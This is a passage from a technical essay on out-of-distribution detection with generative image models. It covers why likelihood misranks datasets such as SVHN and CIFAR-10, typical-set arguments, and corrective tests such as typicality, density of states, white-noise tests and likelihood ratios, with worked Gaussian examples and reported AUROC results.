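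*Probability Density from Latent Diffusion Models for Out-of-Distribution Detection* (Järve, Haavel and Kull, 2025) proves that likelihood is the optimal detector when foreign data are uniformly distributed, a case of the condition from Scott and Blanchard in the opening section. Uniformly random pixels are static, which even a Glow model rejects. Uniformly random features are a more useful stand-in for unfamiliar objects, so moving from pixels to features also changes which foreign inputs likelihood is good at detecting.

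However, the improvement comes from outside the density model. EfficientNet had already learned which differences between pictures matter by training on a large labelled collection, and a model trained only on CIFAR-10 lacks that information. Li and colleagues also fitted their mixtures to features, and a better fit still made a worse detector.

Likelihood tests seem to work on tables of numbers without such preparation. *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?* (2026) compares a plain likelihood test based on a normalizing flow with 13 other methods on 47 datasets. The reversal was consistently rare, and the likelihood test was competitive. The paper attributes this to tables having fewer dimensions than images and weaker correlations between their features.

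Both reasons fit what happens in images. A small advantage per value adds up over thousands of values. An advantage of 1.075 bits per value comes to 3,300 bits for a colour image, but only 16 bits for a 15-column table. And the neighbours of a table column seldom nearly determine it, so a flow has no general-purpose shortcut that works equally well on foreign rows.

A model can give familiar data a higher average likelihood than foreign data and still not be a good detector. Kirichenko and colleagues also tested RealNVP on two particle-physics datasets, one with 15 features and one with 50, training on one class of event and treating the other as foreign. The familiar class had the higher average likelihood every time, but the likelihoods of the two classes overlapped heavily, so the AUROC ranged from 0.71 to 0.88.

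## What even an exact density leaves undecided

Bishop's rule can accept the wrong inputs even when we know the exact density $p$ of the familiar data. Better density estimates may therefore not remove the failures in the last section, where a network had estimated the densities from data.

### Where the samples of a Gaussian lie

A density is a probability per unit of volume, so a region can have the highest density of all and still hold almost no probability because it is small. A Gaussian in many dimensions is the standard example. Treat a small colour photograph as a vector $x$ of $d = 3{,}072$ independent standard Gaussian values. Its log-density is

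$$\ln p(x) = -\tfrac{d}{2}\ln 2\pi - \tfrac12\|x\|^2$$

which peaks at the origin. The squared length $\|x\|^2$ adds up 3,072 squared values that average 1, so it comes to about 3,072, with a standard deviation of 78. The log-density of a typical sample is therefore 1,536 nats below that of the origin, give or take 39. Yet samples lie at a distance of about $\sqrt{3072} = 55.4$ from the origin, nearly all of them between 53 and 58. The chance that a sample lands within a distance of 1 of the origin is below $10^{-4690}$.

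Samples lie so far out because volume grows very fast with distance. Moving from a distance of 50 to 51 multiplies the volume of a thin shell by about $e^{61}$ and divides the density by $e^{50.5}$, so the outer shell holds more probability. Moving from 60 to 61 multiplies the volume by only about $e^{51}$ and divides the density by $e^{60.5}$, so the outer shell holds less. The two effects balance at a distance of about 55.4.

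If zero stands for mid-grey, the origin is a flat grey picture. Bishop's rule with a 95% threshold accepts everything within 56.6 of the origin, so it ranks the flat picture as the most familiar input, although no sample ever looks like it.

Information theory has a name for the region where the samples do fall. The *typical set* contains the outcomes whose log-density is close to the average, which is minus the entropy $H(p)$. For a tolerance $\epsilon$, an outcome $x$ belongs to it if

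$$|-\ln p(x) - H(p)| \le \epsilon$$

The textbook version concerns long sequences of independent draws and averages the log-density over the sequence. The law of large numbers then puts nearly all the probability in the typical set. In our example, the 3,072 independent values play the part of the sequence. The entropy is 4,359 nats, and a tolerance of 118 nats gives the shell between 53.3 and 57.5, which holds about 99.7% of the samples. The flat grey picture is well outside it. (The next section covers detectors built on this idea.)

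### A simpler source can outscore the data

Suppose the foreign images come from a source with density $q$. The average log-density that $p$ gives them splits into two parts:

$$\mathbb{E}_q[\ln p(x)] = \mathbb{E}_q[\ln q(x)] - \mathbb{E}_q\left[\ln\frac{q(x)}{p(x)}\right] = -H(q) - \mathrm{KL}(q,p)$$

For familiar images the KL term is zero, since $p$ is exact, so their average log-density is $-H(p)$. Foreign images therefore score higher on average whenever $H(q) + \mathrm{KL}(q,p) < H(p)$. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem point out that this can happen with a perfect model if the foreign source has much lower entropy than the data.

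For example, keep the Gaussian above as $p$, and let $q$ be a Gaussian whose values have a standard deviation of 0.5. The entropy of $q$ is 2,129 nats lower than that of $p$, and its KL divergence from $p$ is 977 nats. Its samples therefore score 1,152 nats higher on average than familiar samples. They lie about 27.7 from the origin, well inside the shell of familiar samples.

Two sets of log-densities can overlap a lot even when their averages differ, so Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem also bound how often a single foreign input scores higher than a familiar one. Let $\mu$ be the average log-density of foreign inputs minus that of familiar inputs, and let $\sigma^2$ be the sum of the two variances. By Chebyshev's inequality, a random foreign input scores higher than a random familiar one with probability at least $1 - \sigma^2/\mu^2$. In our example $\sigma^2$ is $1{,}536 + 96 = 1{,}632$, so this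 happens at least 99.87% of the time, and the exact density has an AUROC of at most 0.0013.

Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem argue that this is what happens with CIFAR-10 and the house numbers of SVHN, because CIFAR-10 is visibly more complex. They did not measure the entropies, which are hard to estimate in high dimensions. The Glow scores in the last section can't confirm this, since each score is an entropy plus a KL divergence. So the 2.389 bits per value for house numbers and the 3.464 bits for new CIFAR-10 photographs are only upper limits on the two entropies.

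### Density depends on the coordinates

If $x$ lies between 0 and 1 with density $2x$, the value 0.9 has nine times the density of 0.1. If we record $y = x^2$ instead, squaring stretches the line by a factor of $2x$, so the density of $y$ is $2x/2x = 1$ everywhere and the ranking disappears. If we record $x^4$, the density becomes $1/(2x^2)$, which is 50 at $x = 0.1$ and 0.62 at $x = 0.9$, so the ranking reverses. With a 95% threshold, Bishop's rule flags values of $x$ below 0.22 in the original coordinates and above 0.97 in the $x^4$ coordinates, even though all three recordings contain the same information.

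Le Lan and Dinh take this as an objection to density as a test. They propose the principle that, with unlimited data and a perfect model, a detector's verdict on an object should not change when we re-encode the object invertibly. A perfect classifier satisfies this, since a cat is still a cat in another file format. Density does not, and they prove that the problem is as bad as it could be. Take any positive density on a convex region, and any continuous score function $s(x)$ that stays above some positive number. There is an invertible change of coordinates after which the density at each point equals $s(x)$. It changes only one coordinate, replacing the last value $x_D$ by

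$$\int_0^{x_D} \frac{p(x_1,\ldots,x_{D-1},t)}{s(x_1,\ldots,x_{D-1},t)}\,dt$$

Insisting on a standard form, for example by mapping all data to a standard Gaussian as a flow does, doesn't help. Le Lan and Dinh show that in two or more dimensions we can swap the densities of any two points and leave the overall distribution unchanged. The swap rotates a small ball that contains both points, by half a turn at their distance from the centre, fading to zero at the edge.

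The typical set also depends on the choice of coordinates. A suitable change of coordinates makes almost any density uniform, and then every point has exactly the average log-density and so is typical.

They illustrate the problem with pixels. Nearly all the pixels are shades of black, spread evenly over a block of colour space with a volume of 1,000. About one in a thousand is white, within a block of volume 1, so the two groups have the same density. One in 10,000 is a particular dark grey, also within a block of volume 1, so its density is ten times lower. A person would pick out the white pixels as anomalies, but choosing the pixels with the lowest exact density would pick out the grey ones.

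This argument is weaker for digital images because it concerns densities, and relabelling discrete outcomes does not change their probabilities. PixelCNN assigns probabilities to images with whole-number pixel values, and it also ranks house numbers above CIFAR-10. Le Lan and Dinh reply that someone still has to choose how to divide the world into discrete outcomes, for instance how many grey levels to record. That is true, but it doesn't explain why, under the usual choice, the model ranks house numbers higher rather than lower.

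Support detection does not have this problem, because a continuous invertible change of coordinates moves the support along with the points, so a point outside the support stays outside.

### Which foreign data?

A ratio of two densities also doesn't depend on the coordinates, since changing them divides both densities by the same factor. The best detector uses this ratio, by the Neyman–Pearson lemma described in the opening section, so it depends on the foreign density as much as on the familiar one. Using Bishop's rule amounts to assuming that foreign inputs are uniformly distributed in whatever coordinates we chose.

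Nobody tells the detector what the foreign density is, and this limits every method. Zhang, Goldstein and Ranganath (2021), in *Understanding Failures in Out-of-Distribution Detection with Deep Generative Models*, proved that no detector beats chance against all foreign sources, even if it knows $p$ exactly. (They are not the Zhang and colleagues who trained PixelCNN.)

For any given detector, the proof constructs a foreign source on which the detector does no better than chance. A detector reduces each input to a score and flags the input if the score falls in some range. Each foreign input is made by drawing an input from the familiar distribution and replacing it with another that has the same score. The odds of choosing each replacement differ from those under the familiar distribution, so the new source is different. Its scores, however, have exactly the same distribution as the familiar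 scores, so every threshold flags the same share of both, and the AUROC is 0.5. The construction only requires that some different inputs share a score.

Zhang and colleagues use the log-density of a two-dimensional Gaussian as the detection score and move each sample along its circle of equal density until it reaches the diagonal. The resulting out-of-distribution points all lie on a straight line, but their log-densities have exactly the same distribution as those of the Gaussian samples.

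The same trick works in 3,072 dimensions. A picture whose values are all 1 has length $\sqrt{3072}$, so it sits in the middle of the typical set even though it is flat. A source that produces only flat pictures, with brightness chosen to match the lengths of genuine samples, would escape every detector that uses $p(x)$ alone, including any test of typicality.

With real classifiers, too, the best detector depends on the foreign data. Li and colleagues used networks trained on ImageNet and measured how far each input's features lay from those of the training classes. Keeping only the directions that best exposed a given foreign dataset raised the AUROC on that dataset by more than 10 percentage points on average. But for one network, the 32 directions that worked best for photographs of objects outside the ImageNet classes worsened detection of textures and of wild plants and animals.

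In the last section's one-dimensional example, a wrong density beat the exact one. Zhang and colleagues found the same with images. They treated a trained Glow as the true source, so that its density was exact, and used its samples as the familiar data and CelebA as the foreign data. The exact density had an AUROC of 0.96. A smaller Glow, trained briefly on 40,000 of the samples, fitted them worse (3.67 bits per dimension against 3.45) but had an AUROC of 0.98. The gain is small and concerns one pair of sources, but it is consistent with theory. When the foreign density $q$ is known, the best density for telling the two sources apart is proportional to $p/q$, which is generally not the familiar density $p$.

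### When detection is learnable

The theorem allows any foreign source, so the next question is which restrictions on that source make detection possible. *A Closer Look at the Learnability of Out-of-Distribution (OOD) Detection* (Garov and Chaudhuri, 2025) studies a learner that sees only familiar examples but knows a family of possible pairs of familiar and foreign sources. The learner must sort a mixture of familiar and foreign inputs with an error close to the lowest possible.

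Detection is *uniformly* learnable if, for a given acceptable error, the same number of examples is enough for every pair in the family. It is *non-uniformly* learnable if the learner always stops and succeeds, but the number of examples it needs depends on the pair.

Detection can fail even when the familiar and foreign supports don't overlap, because after any finite number of examples the foreign source may still be concentrated on points the learner has not seen. A learner that accepts unseen points may then accept every foreign input, and one that rejects them also rejects new familiar inputs. The same problem arose two sections ago with the collection of languages with one missing number. If a share $\alpha$ of the test inputs is foreign, no learner can guarantee an expected error below $\alpha(1-\alpha)$ for all pairs of sources with non-overlapping supports. This bound is 25% when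 half the inputs are foreign.

Stronger assumptions give better results:

| What the learner may assume | What it accepts | Number of examples |
|---|---|---|
| The supports are more than a known distance $\tau$ apart | Everything within $\tau$ of an example | Depends on the pair; one number is enough if the familiar supports have a known maximum size |
| The supports don't overlap, and the foreign density is smooth to a known degree | Small balls around the examples | As above |
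| The supports don't overlap, and the familiar density is smooth to a known degree | Regions where the estimated density is high enough | As above |
| The supports don't overlap, and the familiar one is convex and has a density | The convex hull of the examples, the smallest convex region that contains them | Depends on the pair, even if the supports have a maximum size |

The third row is Bishop's rule with a guarantee that it rejects every foreign input when the supports don't overlap. The exact density is zero at all those inputs, so any positive threshold is enough.

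The last row has to require a density. Suppose nearly all the probability of familiar inputs lies on the edge of a circle. The hull of finitely many examples is then a polygon that touches the edge only at its corners, so it misses almost all new familiar inputs.

Photographs don't fit these conditions well. They don't form a convex set, since the average of two photographs is a double exposure. There may be a gap in pixel space between photographs and house numbers, but the guarantee is then impractical in the worst case, because the number of balls needed to cover a region of size $R$ grows like $(R/\tau)^{3072}$, which is $2^{3072}$ even when $R = 2\tau$. Garov and Chaudhuri suggest that practical detectors may succeed because real data are better behaved than the theory assumes.

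### Typical set or estimation error

Researchers disagree about why image models give house numbers such high densities. According to the *typical-set hypothesis*, the true density of CIFAR-10 is also high at house numbers, but they never turn up among the photographs because they occupy too little volume, like the flat grey picture under the Gaussian. Others think the true density there is zero or nearly so, and the models have estimated it wrongly. Better models would lower these densities only if the second explanation is right.

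Zhang and colleagues argue that estimation error is the better explanation. The typical-set hypothesis requires the supports of CIFAR-10 and SVHN to overlap, and they find it implausible that the CIFAR-10 source would ever produce an image of a house number. They concede that nobody can test this. They also point out that if the supports do overlap, no detector can separate the two datasets perfectly. This point is weaker, because the overlap could be so small that the unavoidable error would never show up in practice.

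Zhang and colleagues also object that the typical set is an arbitrary choice. Suppose 100 coins each land heads 75% of the time. The most probable sequence is all heads, which is $3^{25}$, or about 850 billion, times as probable as any particular sequence with 75 heads. The typical set excludes it because the set contains only sequences with close to 75 heads. Replacing one of those sequences with all heads would give a set of the same size with a slightly higher total probability. So small size and high probability are no reason to prefer the typical set. It differs in that its members are nearly equally probable, and Zhang and colleagues see no reason to base a detector on that property.

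Their explanation starts from how little the error raises the model's loss. Suppose the true source produces a million different items with equal probability, and there are 10,000 foreign items that it never produces. A model that takes 1% of the probability from the genuine items and shares it equally among the foreign ones gives each foreign item a probability of $10^{-6}$ and each genuine item $0.99 \times 10^{-6}$, so it ranks every foreign item above every genuine one. Yet its loss on genuine items rises by only 0.01 nats, and 99 of every 100 samples are still genuine. With 100 foreign items, the same misranking raises the loss by only 0.0001 nats. There are far fewer smooth pictures than textured ones, so a model of photographs may well rank house numbers above photographs in the same way.

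The Glow model in the last section gave a typical house number $2^{3300}$ times the density of a typical photograph. If house numbers have, say, 1.2 bits per value less entropy than photographs, there are about $2^{3686}$ times fewer typical house numbers than typical photographs. The model would then produce one house number in about $2^{386}$ samples, which explains why its samples never include them. But the same arithmetic applies to the true source under the typical-set hypothesis, so counting samples can't decide between the two explanations.

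Le Lan and Dinh reply that adding even a little Gaussian noise to either dataset makes its density positive everywhere, so the supports overlap. They also doubt our intuitions about separate regions in so many dimensions. However, overlap alone doesn't make the density high. Suppose the noise has a standard deviation of one grey level, and the nearest photograph differs from a house number by 20 grey levels in each of its 3,072 values. The exact log-density is then lower at the house number than at the photograph by about $3{,}072 \times 20^2/2$, or 614,400 nats. The typical-set hypothesis therefore requires a source that sometimes produces pictures very close to house numbers.

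Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem attribute the reversal to entropy but, as noted in the last section, accept that poor fit may also contribute.

On balance, the evidence favours estimation error for these image pairs. The last section's Glows, trained on quite different datasets, ranked images almost identically, which would be unlikely if each had learned the exact density of its own data. Zhang and colleagues also trained PixelCNN++ to fit FashionMNIST while lowering the likelihood of MNIST digits, much as Kirichenko and colleagues had done with flows. The AUROC rose from 0.097 to 1.000, and the average log-likelihood on FashionMNIST fell only from −1,550 to −1,562. So the same architecture can represent a density that fits FashionMNIST almost as well and gives the digits low likelihood, but ordinary training doesn't find it. The entropy argument still helps explain the direction of the error,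 because raising the density of a small, simple set of images takes almost no probability mass.

### Measured densities of photographs

In the Gaussian picture, nearly all samples have about the same log-density. *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching* (Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli, 2025) tested this on real photographs with a network that outputs a log-density directly.

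An ordinary diffusion model learns only the slope of the log-density. If the data form two clusters with nothing between them, the slopes inside each cluster aren't enough to determine how much denser one is than the other. Enough noise makes the clusters merge, so the missing information is in how the density changes as the noise grows. Guth and colleagues give their network a noisy image and the noise variance, and train it to match both the slope with respect to the image and the rate of change with respect to the variance. At the highest noise level the distribution is almost a Gaussian with known entropy, which fixes the overall scale.

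On 64 by 64 pixel ImageNet photographs, this model scored 3.36 bits per dimension, against 3.81 for Glow and 2.99 for the best recent flow in the comparison. Differences in data preparation can shift such figures by half a bit. Although the model learns an explicit density, it removed noise at least as well as an ordinary diffusion network at all but the lowest noise levels. *Learning Normalized Energy Models for Linear Inverse Problems* (2026) extends the method to noise that is stronger in some directions than in others, and again reports that the additional objective improves denoising.

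They then computed the log-densities of 50,000 greyscale test images. The most and least probable images differed in density by a factor of about $10^{14{,}000}$. For a standard Gaussian with the same 4,096 dimensions, the factor among 50,000 samples would be below $10^{200}$. So photographs do not lie in a thin shell of nearly equal density.

Improbable photographs appear only because there are so many of them. The total probability of the images at a given density is that density times the volume they occupy, so for low-density images to appear, the volume must grow almost exactly as fast as the density falls. Guth and colleagues estimate from the average log-density that about $10^{5{,}180}$ of the $10^{9{,}860}$ possible greyscale images of this size are photographs like those in ImageNet.

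The log-densities follow a Gumbel distribution, a skewed curve that usually describes the largest of many random values. Its long tail consists of highly probable images, which show small objects on blank backgrounds, while the least probable images are full of dense texture. Changing an image's brightness has little effect on its density, but raising its contrast lowers it. The log-densities of CelebA and CIFAR-10 images have the same skewed shape.

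This weakens the typical set as a guide to what is familiar. A tolerance wide enough to include most photographs has to span thousands of powers of ten in probability density, and a simple picture from outside the dataset can easily fall within it. The least and most probable photographs are about 11 bits per value apart, roughly ten times the average gap between SVHN and CIFAR-10 in the last section, though the datasets and models differ.

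These are still estimates. To check them, Guth and colleagues trained two networks on separate sets of 100,000 images each, and the networks gave almost the same log-density to every image. This agreement rules out large errors that depend on which images a network was trained on, but not errors that both networks share because of their architecture. The agreement between Glows trained on different datasets shows that such shared errors occur.

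Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024), in *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, looked for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. Their method runs the usual sampler until it reaches some noise level, then removes the remaining noise without adding new randomness, which steers towards the most probable result. On CIFAR-10 they compared its output with 512 ordinary samples at each of several noise levels, and no ordinary sample had a higher likelihood.

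The resulting images don't look like the training data. They are blank if the method takes over at a high noise level, cartoon-like at a moderate level, and blurry at a low level. The training sets contained no cartoons. So a good generator can assign very high density to regions that its own sampler never reaches, as the Gaussian does around the origin.

Karczewski and colleagues also blurred photographs of faces. Blurring always raised the likelihood, and stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 images, the log-likelihood had a 97% correlation with the size of the compressed image file. These images included seven levels of blur, some extreme, so the correlation may be lower among ordinary sharp photographs.

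The cartoons don't rule out either explanation of the reversed rankings. The cartoons might have a high true density and occupy a tiny volume, or the model might be wrong about them. Guth and colleagues warn that training does not control the learned density outside the support of the data, so detection of foreign inputs may be unreliable. They describe this as a limitation of all current score-based models. The training loss only compares slopes at noisy versions of the training images. At low noise levels these never come near a cartoon, so the loss does not correct the density there.

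## Typicality tests and corrected likelihood scores

If a model gives some foreign images too high a density, we can flag inputs with unusually high density as well as those with unusually low density. *Detecting Out-of-Distribution Inputs to Deep Generative Models Using Typicality* (Nalisnick, Matsukawa et al., 2019) turned this idea into a statistical test. The test takes a batch of $M$ inputs, all assumed to come from the same source, and a model whose likelihood we can compute or closely approximate.

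### The typicality test

1. Estimate the model's entropy $\hat H$ as the average negative log-likelihood of its training data.
2. Draw 50 random batches of $M$ inputs, with replacement, from validation data that the model did not train on. Record how far each batch's average negative log-likelihood lies from $\hat H$. (Statisticians call this kind of resampling a *bootstrap*.)
3. Set the tolerance $\epsilon$ so that 99% of those distances fall below it.
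4. Flag a new batch $x_1, \ldots, x_M$ if

$$\left|\frac1M\sum_{m=1}^{M} -\ln p(x_m) - \hat H\right| > \epsilon$$

Strictly, step 1 should use the model's own samples, since the test concerns the model's entropy. Nalisnick and colleagues tried this, and it mostly worked worse than using training data. With a Glow trained on FashionMNIST and batches of 25 images, the test flagged every batch from NotMNIST, a set of pictures of letters, when it used training data, but none when it used samples. This was because the likelihoods of the samples were more spread out.

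The 3,072-dimensional standard Gaussian from the last section illustrates the test. Its entropy is 4,359 nats, and the log-density of a single sample has a standard deviation of 39 nats, so the 99% tolerance is about 101 nats for one input and about 20 nats for a batch of 25. Foreign inputs whose values have variance 0.5 instead of 1 have a squared length of about 1,536 instead of 3,072. Their log-density is therefore about 768 nats, or almost 20 standard deviations, above that of a typical sample, so the test rejects even a single such input, which Bishop's rule would accept.

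A vector with one entry of 55.4 and zeros everywhere else passes the typicality test. Since $55.4^2$ is about 3,072, its log-density is exactly what we expect of a sample, so the test can't detect it at any tolerance or batch size. But a given entry of a Gaussian sample is that large with a probability of about $10^{-669}$, so the model would never produce this vector. With larger batches, errors can also cancel, because the test compares only averages. For example, a batch of two inputs with variances 0.5 and 1.5 passes.

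On images, Nalisnick and colleagues measured the share of batches that the test flagged:

| Model and training data | Foreign images | $M=2$ | $M=10$ | $M=25$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Glow, SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 98% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 42% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | SVHN | 78% | 100% | 100% |
| Glow, ImageNet | CIFAR-10 | 2% | 20% | 74% |
| Glow, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 14% | 100% | 100% |
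| Glow, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 8% | 69% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | MNIST | 56% | 100% | 100% |
| PixelCNN, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 1% | 1% | 1% |
| VAE, FashionMNIST | NotMNIST | 99% | 100% | 100% |

The typicality test raised false alarms on at most 5% of batches of new images from the training source. With ten images per batch, it detected house numbers under a model trained on CIFAR-10, the best-known failure case. With a PixelCNN trained on FashionMNIST, it could not detect NotMNIST at any batch size because the likelihoods of the two datasets were almost identical, but with a VAE trained on FashionMNIST it needed only two images. The test did even worse at detecting CIFAR-10 with a Glow trained on CelebA faces. The average likelihood of CIFAR-10 images was closer to the training average than that of new CelebA faces was, so any tolerance that rejected CIFAR-10 would also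 reject new faces. With a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the test flagged batches of 150 CIFAR-100 images only about 20% of the time.

Morningstar, Ham and colleagues (2020), in *Density of States Estimation for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, explain why single inputs are so much harder than batches. Let $p$ be the true distribution, $q$ the model and $s$ the batch size. The probability that a genuine batch falls outside the tolerance satisfies

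$$P(\text{outside})\cdot\epsilon^2 \le \mathrm{KL}(p,q)^2 + \tfrac1s \mathrm{Var}_p[\log q(x)]$$

Maximum likelihood training reduces the KL term but does not specifically reduce the variance, which shrinks only with a larger batch. In the Gaussian example, the KL term is zero and the variance is 1,536. For a tolerance of 118 nats, the bound is 11% for one input and 0.4% for a batch of 25. The variance is much larger for photographs, whose densities Guth and colleagues found to vary over thousands of powers of ten.

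The test adds one assumption, that foreign inputs have a different average likelihood from familiar ones. Where it succeeds, the likelihood already contained the information needed to detect them, and Bishop's rule was the wrong way to use it. But a difference in likelihood may reflect only how smooth the images are, and it is weak evidence of whether the model has learned what its training images show.

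### Tests that use more than one number

A flow's log-likelihood is the sum of a latent log-density and a volume term. Suppose these are typically −100 and +50 for images like the training data, and −80 and +30 for other images. Both sums are −50, so no test on the likelihood can separate the two groups, but a test on either term can. Morningstar and colleagues found roughly this pattern when they plotted the two terms of the Glow trained on faces for face images and CIFAR-10 photographs.

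The *density of states estimator* starts from a trained model and computes several statistics for every training example. For Glow these are the log-likelihood and its two terms. For a VAE there are five, including how well the decoder reconstructs the input. The method then fits a one-dimensional kernel density estimate, the Parzen window of the opening section, to each statistic. A new input's score is the sum of the log-densities of its statistics. The method sets the threshold to reject a chosen share of validation examples. This score treats the statistics as independent, but Glow's are not, because the log-likelihood is the sum of the other two. A variant replaces the separate densities with a one-class support vector machine, which fits a single boundary around all the statistics.

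For a Glow trained on CelebA, the AUROC against CIFAR-10 was 0.404 for the likelihood, 0.634 for the typicality test applied to single images, 0.861 for the density of states and 0.949 for the variant. For a Glow trained on CIFAR-10, the AUROC against SVHN rose from 0.064 with the likelihood to 0.870 with the typicality test and 0.973 with the density of states. No method did well when images differed only in content. The best AUROC was 0.571 against CIFAR-100 and 0.533 against upside-down CIFAR-10 photographs.

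This assumption is weaker than the previous one, because a foreign input only has to be unusual in one of the chosen statistics. All of the statistics come from the trained model, so the model contains information that the likelihood loses by adding its terms together. But the test depends on which statistics are chosen, as the spike vector shows. If the flow leaves its inputs unchanged, which is the perfect flow for Gaussian data, the volume term is always zero and the latent log-density equals the log-likelihood. The spike therefore has ordinary values of all three statistics.

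Wang, Dai and colleagues (2020), in *Further Analysis of Outlier Detection with Deep Generative Models*, looked at the order of an image's values as well as their total. Their *white-noise test* has these steps:

1. Go through the image's $d$ values in a fixed order and predict each from the ones before it, for instance with a PixelCNN++.
2. Subtract the prediction from the actual value and divide by the typical size of the error. For familiar images the resulting sequence $T_1, \ldots, T_d$ should be *white noise*, with mean 0, variance 1 and no correlation between positions.
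3. For each distance $l$ up to a maximum $L$, estimate the correlation $\hat\rho_l$ between values $l$ places apart, and compute $Q = d\sum_l \hat\rho_l^2$.
4. Flag the image if $Q$ is larger than it is for nearly all familiar images.

They set $L$ to 1,200 but kept only multiples of 96, which are the distances between a pixel and those directly below it in a colour image 32 pixels wide. That leaves 12 distances, so $Q$ is about 12 for independent Gaussian errors. A single correlation of 0.3 adds about 276. The test therefore relies on the specific assumption that the model's errors on foreign images will be correlated vertically.

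For the standard Gaussian the best prediction is always zero, so the white-noise test is applied to the input itself. Wang and colleagues consider inputs that repeat the same two values, where the pair is a random point on a circle of radius $\sqrt 2$. The squared length is exactly $d$, so the typicality test passes them, while the white-noise test finds a correlation of 1. The two tests miss different inputs. The white-noise test passes inputs of variance 0.5, because they have no correlations. It also passes the spike, because multiplying the spike by a shifted copy of itself gives zero everywhere.

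To see how much a deep model contributes, Wang and colleagues also ran the tests with a multivariate Gaussian fitted to the pixels. The table gives AUROC values. The "two-sided" test flags likelihoods far from the median in either direction, much like the typicality test for a single image.

| Trained on | Foreign images | Model | Likelihood | Two-sided | White noise |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.16 | 0.69 | 0.83 |
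| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | Gaussian | 0.02 | 0.76 | 0.95 |
| CelebA | SVHN | PixelCNN++ | 0.15 | 0.78 | 0.93 |
| CelebA | SVHN | Gaussian | 0.03 | 0.80 | 0.99 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | PixelCNN++ | 0.88 | 0.77 | 0.97 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | Gaussian | 0.77 | 0.69 | 0.67 |

The Gaussian reproduces the reversed ranking of house numbers, so the reversal can occur without a neural network. The same Gaussian detects the house numbers when the white-noise test replaces the likelihood, even though it can't generate anything that looks like a photograph. Wang and colleagues take their test's success as a sign that deep models are better calibrated than the likelihood suggests. I think their Gaussian result weakens this interpretation somewhat, because the test evidently needs only the correlations between pixels to succeed on these pairs of datasets.

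They also recognized that problem with the datasets, and built a harder comparison by removing the CIFAR-100 classes that resemble those of CIFAR-10. The two collections share their low-level statistics, and the white-noise test's score fell to 0.58 with PixelCNN++ and 0.60 with the Gaussian. It rose to 0.84 when they applied the test to the residual left after subtracting a VAE's reconstruction from each image. This is better evidence that a generative model had learned something about content, since the linear prediction alone could not reach that score.

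### Subtracting what all images share

Another repair keeps the likelihood but removes the part unrelated to the training source. Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) developed it in *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection* for classifiers that identify bacteria from DNA, which will encounter uncatalogued species and should flag them. They trained an autoregressive network on sequences from known classes, and its likelihood separated these sequences from those of newly discovered classes with an AUROC of only 0.626. The likelihood depended heavily on the share of the letters G and C in a sequence, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria and is a poor indicator of whether a species is known.

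Their method trains a second network of the same design on corrupted copies of the data, in which each letter or pixel value changes to a random other one with some probability, usually 10% to 20%. The corruption destroys distinctive patterns and leaves the overall composition, so the second network serves as a *background model* $p_0$. The score is

$$\log p(x) - \log p_0(x)$$

and a low value marks an input as foreign. If both models fit the background equally well, its contribution cancels.

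For example, if the neighbourhood-only PixelCNN described earlier were the background for the full PixelCNN, a CIFAR-10 photograph would gain about 400 bits on average and a house number none, which would rank them correctly. The full model already contained this information, but it made up only about 400 of the total 9,585 bits.

The method assumes that foreign inputs share the training data's background and differ in the patterns that the corruption destroys. Ren and colleagues also used foreign data to choose the corruption rate. They tuned it on NotMNIST before testing on MNIST, on greyscale copies of CIFAR-10 before testing on SVHN, and on bacteria discovered between 2011 and 2016 before testing on later ones. They also show that one can tune it on simulated foreign data.

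Other groups have had mixed results with the method. *Shaken, and Stirred* (2022) reports results slightly below the published values with PixelCNN++. With a small PixelCNN++ trained on CIFAR-10, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 0.79 against SVHN, compared with 0.11 for the plain likelihood, but only 0.04 against images of a single colour and 0.45 against their CIFAR-100 subset. With the standard, larger PixelCNN++, the ratio flagged new CIFAR-10 photographs as foreign, with an AUROC above 0.9 against the training images, so they had to use the smaller model and train it for only 20 rounds. For a Glow, Morningstar and colleagues found that the ratio gave an AUROC of 0.064 against SVHN, the same as the plain likelihood. They suspect that the split into background and content suits autoregressive models better.

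Schirrmeister and colleagues trained their background model on a broad collection of images instead of corrupted data. The ratio is then high for images that are more probable among the training images than among images in general. By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, this ratio is the best detector if foreign images resemble the broad collection. They also tried using only the last, most global part of Glow's latent vector, which removes local structure without requiring a second model.

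An ordinary file compressor can also stand in for the background model. Serrà, Álvarez and colleagues (2019), in *Input complexity and out-of-distribution detection with likelihood-based generative models*, had noticed that simpler images get higher likelihoods. They compress the image without loss and divide the file's length in bits by the number of values to get $L(x)$. With the log-likelihood $\ell(x)$ in the same units, the score is

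$$S(x) = -\ell(x) - L(x)$$

and a high value marks the image as foreign. The score is negative when the model would compress the image better than the ordinary program does. Suppose a photograph takes 3.5 bits per value under the model and 6 as a file, and a house number takes 2.4 and 4. The scores are −2.5 and −1.6, so the house number is more foreign even though its likelihood is higher. Salehi and colleagues describe this as a likelihood ratio in which a universal compressor assigns $x$ the probability $2^{-L(x)}$. Serrà and colleagues tried the PNG, JPEG2000 and FLIF formats, and FLIF nearly always gave the shortest file.

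The correction assumes that the model beats the compressor by a wider margin on familiar images than on foreign ones. How well this holds seems to depend heavily on the model. For CelebA against SVHN, Wang and colleagues got an AUROC of 1.00 with PixelCNN++, while Kim and Yoon got 0.80 with a residual flow. A flow-matching model, described below, gave 0.08. In one of Wang and colleagues' tests on synthetic images, the foreign images were slightly more complex than the familiar ones, and the corrected score of PixelCNN++ fell to 0.48. When the correction works, as when the background model does, the generative model has learned more about its own data than a general-purpose program contains, but the likelihood alone doesn't reveal it.

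### The same tests on a recent flow

Researchers still use several of these tests. *OOD Detection for EEG-based Machine Learning in High-Risk Environments* (2026) includes typicality and the density of states among its methods for recordings of brain activity. In *The Signal in the Noise*, Bomatter, Geary and Gouk (2026) compared the older tests on images, using flows trained by *flow matching*. Such a flow learns a velocity for every point and time. Following these velocities turns a noise vector into an image, and following them backwards turns an image into noise.

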